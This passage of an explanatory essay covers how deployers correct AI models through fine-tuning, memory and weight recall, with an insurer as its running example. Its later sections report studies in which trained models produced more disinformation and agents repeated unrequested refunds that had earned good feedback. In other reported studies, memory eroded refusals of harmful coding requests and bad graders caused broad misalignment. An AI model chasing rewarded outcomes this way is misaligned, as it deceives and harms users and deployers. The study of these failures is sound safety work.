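Open-weight models are an alternative. In February 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a similar service for models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that companies including Thomson Reuters and Cisco are exploring more extensive training of their own. Thomson Reuters first tried lightly fine-tuning commercial models, which made them better at the targeted tasks but worse at others.

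Training on users' corrections has worked at a large scale. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied a code completion tool with over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud. For each suggestion, the system recorded the surrounding code and what the programmer finally left in the suggestion's place. The team trained a model on 50,000 of these final versions. Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. A final version provides much more information than a thumbs-up because it includes the code the programmer settled on. But that code may be a quick hack, and the acceptance rate is only a proxy for the quality of the suggestions.

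### Learning from one bit

Memory can change an agent's behaviour without changing its weights. After each job, the agent writes down a lesson, and it can search these lessons before the next job. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested how much an agent can learn this way when it is told only whether it succeeded.

They used 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. The agent had to find the relevant rules in about 700 policy documents, and a program checked whether it had left the bank's database in the correct state. It attempted every task four times, with all the tasks coming round once before any of them repeated. Tablan and colleagues compared three conditions:

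- The agent could search the documents but remembered nothing between attempts.
- It had a memory and received a one-bit verdict, success or failure, after each attempt.
- It had a memory and received the verdict and, after a failure, the correct sequence of actions.

| Agent | No memory | One-bit verdict | Verdict and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

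The figures are average success rates over the four attempts. The one-bit verdict raised Mistral's rate by 3.9 percentage points (plausible range 0.8 to 7.2). After a failure, the verdict alone let the agent record only what to avoid, because it still didn't know the right action. With corrections, it solved 22 tasks that it had never solved without memory, compared with 5 when it had only the verdict. An insurer that marks a claim as "reopened" is giving only a verdict, so it is probably worth an extra minute for an adjuster to note what the summary should have contained.

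Memories also transferred between models. Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with lessons generated by Claude, and Claude's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with lessons generated by Mistral. A correction stored in memory could therefore remain useful after the model that generated it is retired, unlike a correction made by fine-tuning that model.

However, the verdicts in this experiment were immediate and always correct, whereas an insurer's arrive months late and are sometimes wrong. The agent also met the same 97 tasks repeatedly, so the results show that it learned about recurring situations, not that it improved generally. Tablan and colleagues ran each condition once and used their own company's memory system.

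### One attempt and one piece of feedback

In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which each task arrives once and the user comments once. They built one stream of 1,800 AI research tasks and another of 2,000 office-work tasks. For each task, a small model produced files such as spreadsheets, and a simulated user returned a score and a written comment.

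One attempt provides little to learn from, because even an accurate low score doesn't show what a better attempt would look like. Tan and colleagues' method therefore generates more attempts later:

1. It saves a copy of the files before the agent starts.
2. After the user comments, it runs the same task seven more times on copies of those files.
3. The original, untrained model turns the user's feedback into a list of criteria and scores the seven new attempts against it.
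4. Training makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The model's scores may be too high, but an error shared by all seven attempts doesn't change which one scores highest. Tan and colleagues show that if the remaining errors are at most ε, choosing the attempt with the highest score loses at most 2ε compared with choosing the best one. For example, if the best of seven attempts is on average 15 points better than a single attempt and the remaining errors are at most 5 points, the chosen attempt is on average at least 5 points better than a single attempt.

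The table shows how much each method raised the small model Gemma4-E4B-IT's average score, on a 100-point scale, while the model worked through the tasks.

| Method | AI research | Office work |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve successful past cases | +2.5 | +0.9 |
| Write reusable skills from feedback | −1.1 | −6.5 |
| Train on the single attempt | +5.6 | −0.4 |
| Train on seven extra attempts | +10.7 | +4.5 |

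The extra attempts helped most in both streams, and the model's scores on general ability tests barely changed. In a short test on the research tasks, the method still outperformed the original model when half of the feedback was missing and when 80% was misleading. Memory did worse here than in the bank experiment, probably because these tasks were less repetitive and small models often failed to read or apply their stored skills.

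This approach suits work on files, which a computer can copy and redo overnight. An insurer could use it to have its model practise writing summaries from saved transcripts, but couldn't rerun the phone calls themselves without a simulated caller.

### When the deployer improves the wrong thing

An insurer that trains a model on its own results also decides what counts as a good result, so it may end up rewarding low settlements. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when companies train models to win customers. Two small open models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, and simulated audiences chose between competing versions. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions and on the audiences' reasons for their choices.

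| Share of messages with the problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama: misrepresentation in sales pitches | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen: disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen: disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama: disinformation in social media posts | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that commercial training can increase harmful content than that the increase is large. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original's in 56% of 925 comparisons, so a company that watched only its sales would probably consider the training a success.

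A local correction can also harm the deployer. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 test cases in which an agent's memory contained past actions and the feedback they had received. In one example, a customer-service agent offered refunds that nobody had requested, because refunds had earned good feedback before. In over 60% of the cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had scored well, at the expense of the user or the business. The researchers chose these cases to expose the problem, so the figure doesn't measure how often it occurs in practice.

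### When safety training wears off

Correcting a model locally can weaken its safety training even if the new data are harmless. *GR-SAP* (2026) reports that several models gave more harmful answers as they trained on ordinary mathematics problems. Mixing in safety examples at a ratio of 0.1 greatly reduced this effect. An insurer that fine-tunes a model would therefore benefit from including such examples, though it may not have the provider's original ones.

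Memory can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues let an agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies from three rounds of normal programming tasks. Before this, it refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests. With the strategies in its prompt and its weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

A bad grader may be a greater danger. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training models with graders that rewarded wrong answers in narrow fields such as car maintenance advice. The models then began to misbehave more broadly. An insurer that marks underpaid claims as successes also rewards some wrong answers. I expect a much weaker effect in that case because most of the insurer's labels are right, but the risk is a good reason to check the labels before training on them.

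OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories, including hate, self-harm and violence, and blocks models that fail too often. Deployers lose this useful check if they train downloaded weights on their own machines. The check wouldn't catch an assistant that had become better at underpaying people. It also runs only after a fine-tuning job, so an assistant's memory can grow for months without triggering it.

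To avoid making unannounced updates of its own, an insurer should therefore treat each significant change to an agent's memory as a new version, with a date, a label on every call and a new round of safety tests.

### Forty-nine insurers with the same fault

If one of 50 insurers corrects its own copy of the assistant, the other 49 copies still have the fault. There is little direct evidence on how long faults last this way, but several results suggest that the other insurers would benefit from the correction. When the Tencent team gave its corrected model to programmers outside the company, acceptance rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, a larger gain than inside the company. In the bank experiment, each model improved when given the other's lessons.

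An agent's memory could make lessons easier to share with the provider. Tablan and colleagues' agents stored each lesson as a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". An insurer could send the provider the rule "when a caller doesn't mention pain, write 'none reported so far'" without revealing anything about a driver. The insurer might still refuse to help its rivals, but it would have less reason to worry about privacy. The provider could test the rule with other insurers and then train the next model to follow it.

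In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a version of that last step. Their system collects records of what a model did on the user's side, extracts lessons from them and trains the model to act on those lessons without having them in its prompt. The provider needs no scores and no access to the user's systems. In tests on two small text games, the model improved over successive rounds. But the game records already included the outcome, such as the player falling into a hole, because it was visible immediately. The outcome of an accident call comes months after the transcript ends, so the insurer would have to add it to the record.

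For most faults, the insurer should probably change the instructions first, because it can do so the same day and undo the change just as quickly. It should then send the provider the new rule and a few test calls that expose the fault. Fine-tuning makes more sense for faults that keep returning despite clear instructions.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A provider that hosts its model can replace it for every customer. OpenAI reserves the right to retire a model faster than usual if there is a safety problem. A provider that has released its model's weights can publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one, but it can't delete private copies or make anyone install the new files. Correcting the original also doesn't change any versions that other people have fine-tuned or compressed. A licence might allow the provider to forbid further use, but the provider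 would first have to find the users.

Retiring a model can take months even when only a few companies have it. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its API on April 20, 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud service listed an end date of September 10, 143 days later. Amazon could still switch that model off, which nobody can do once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights.

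Permanent copies make it easier to find the cause of a fault. An insurer that keeps the weights it used in March can rerun that month's calls five years later and know that the model hasn't changed. If the provider publishes the test calls along with the corrected weights, anyone still running an old or modified copy can check whether it has the same fault.
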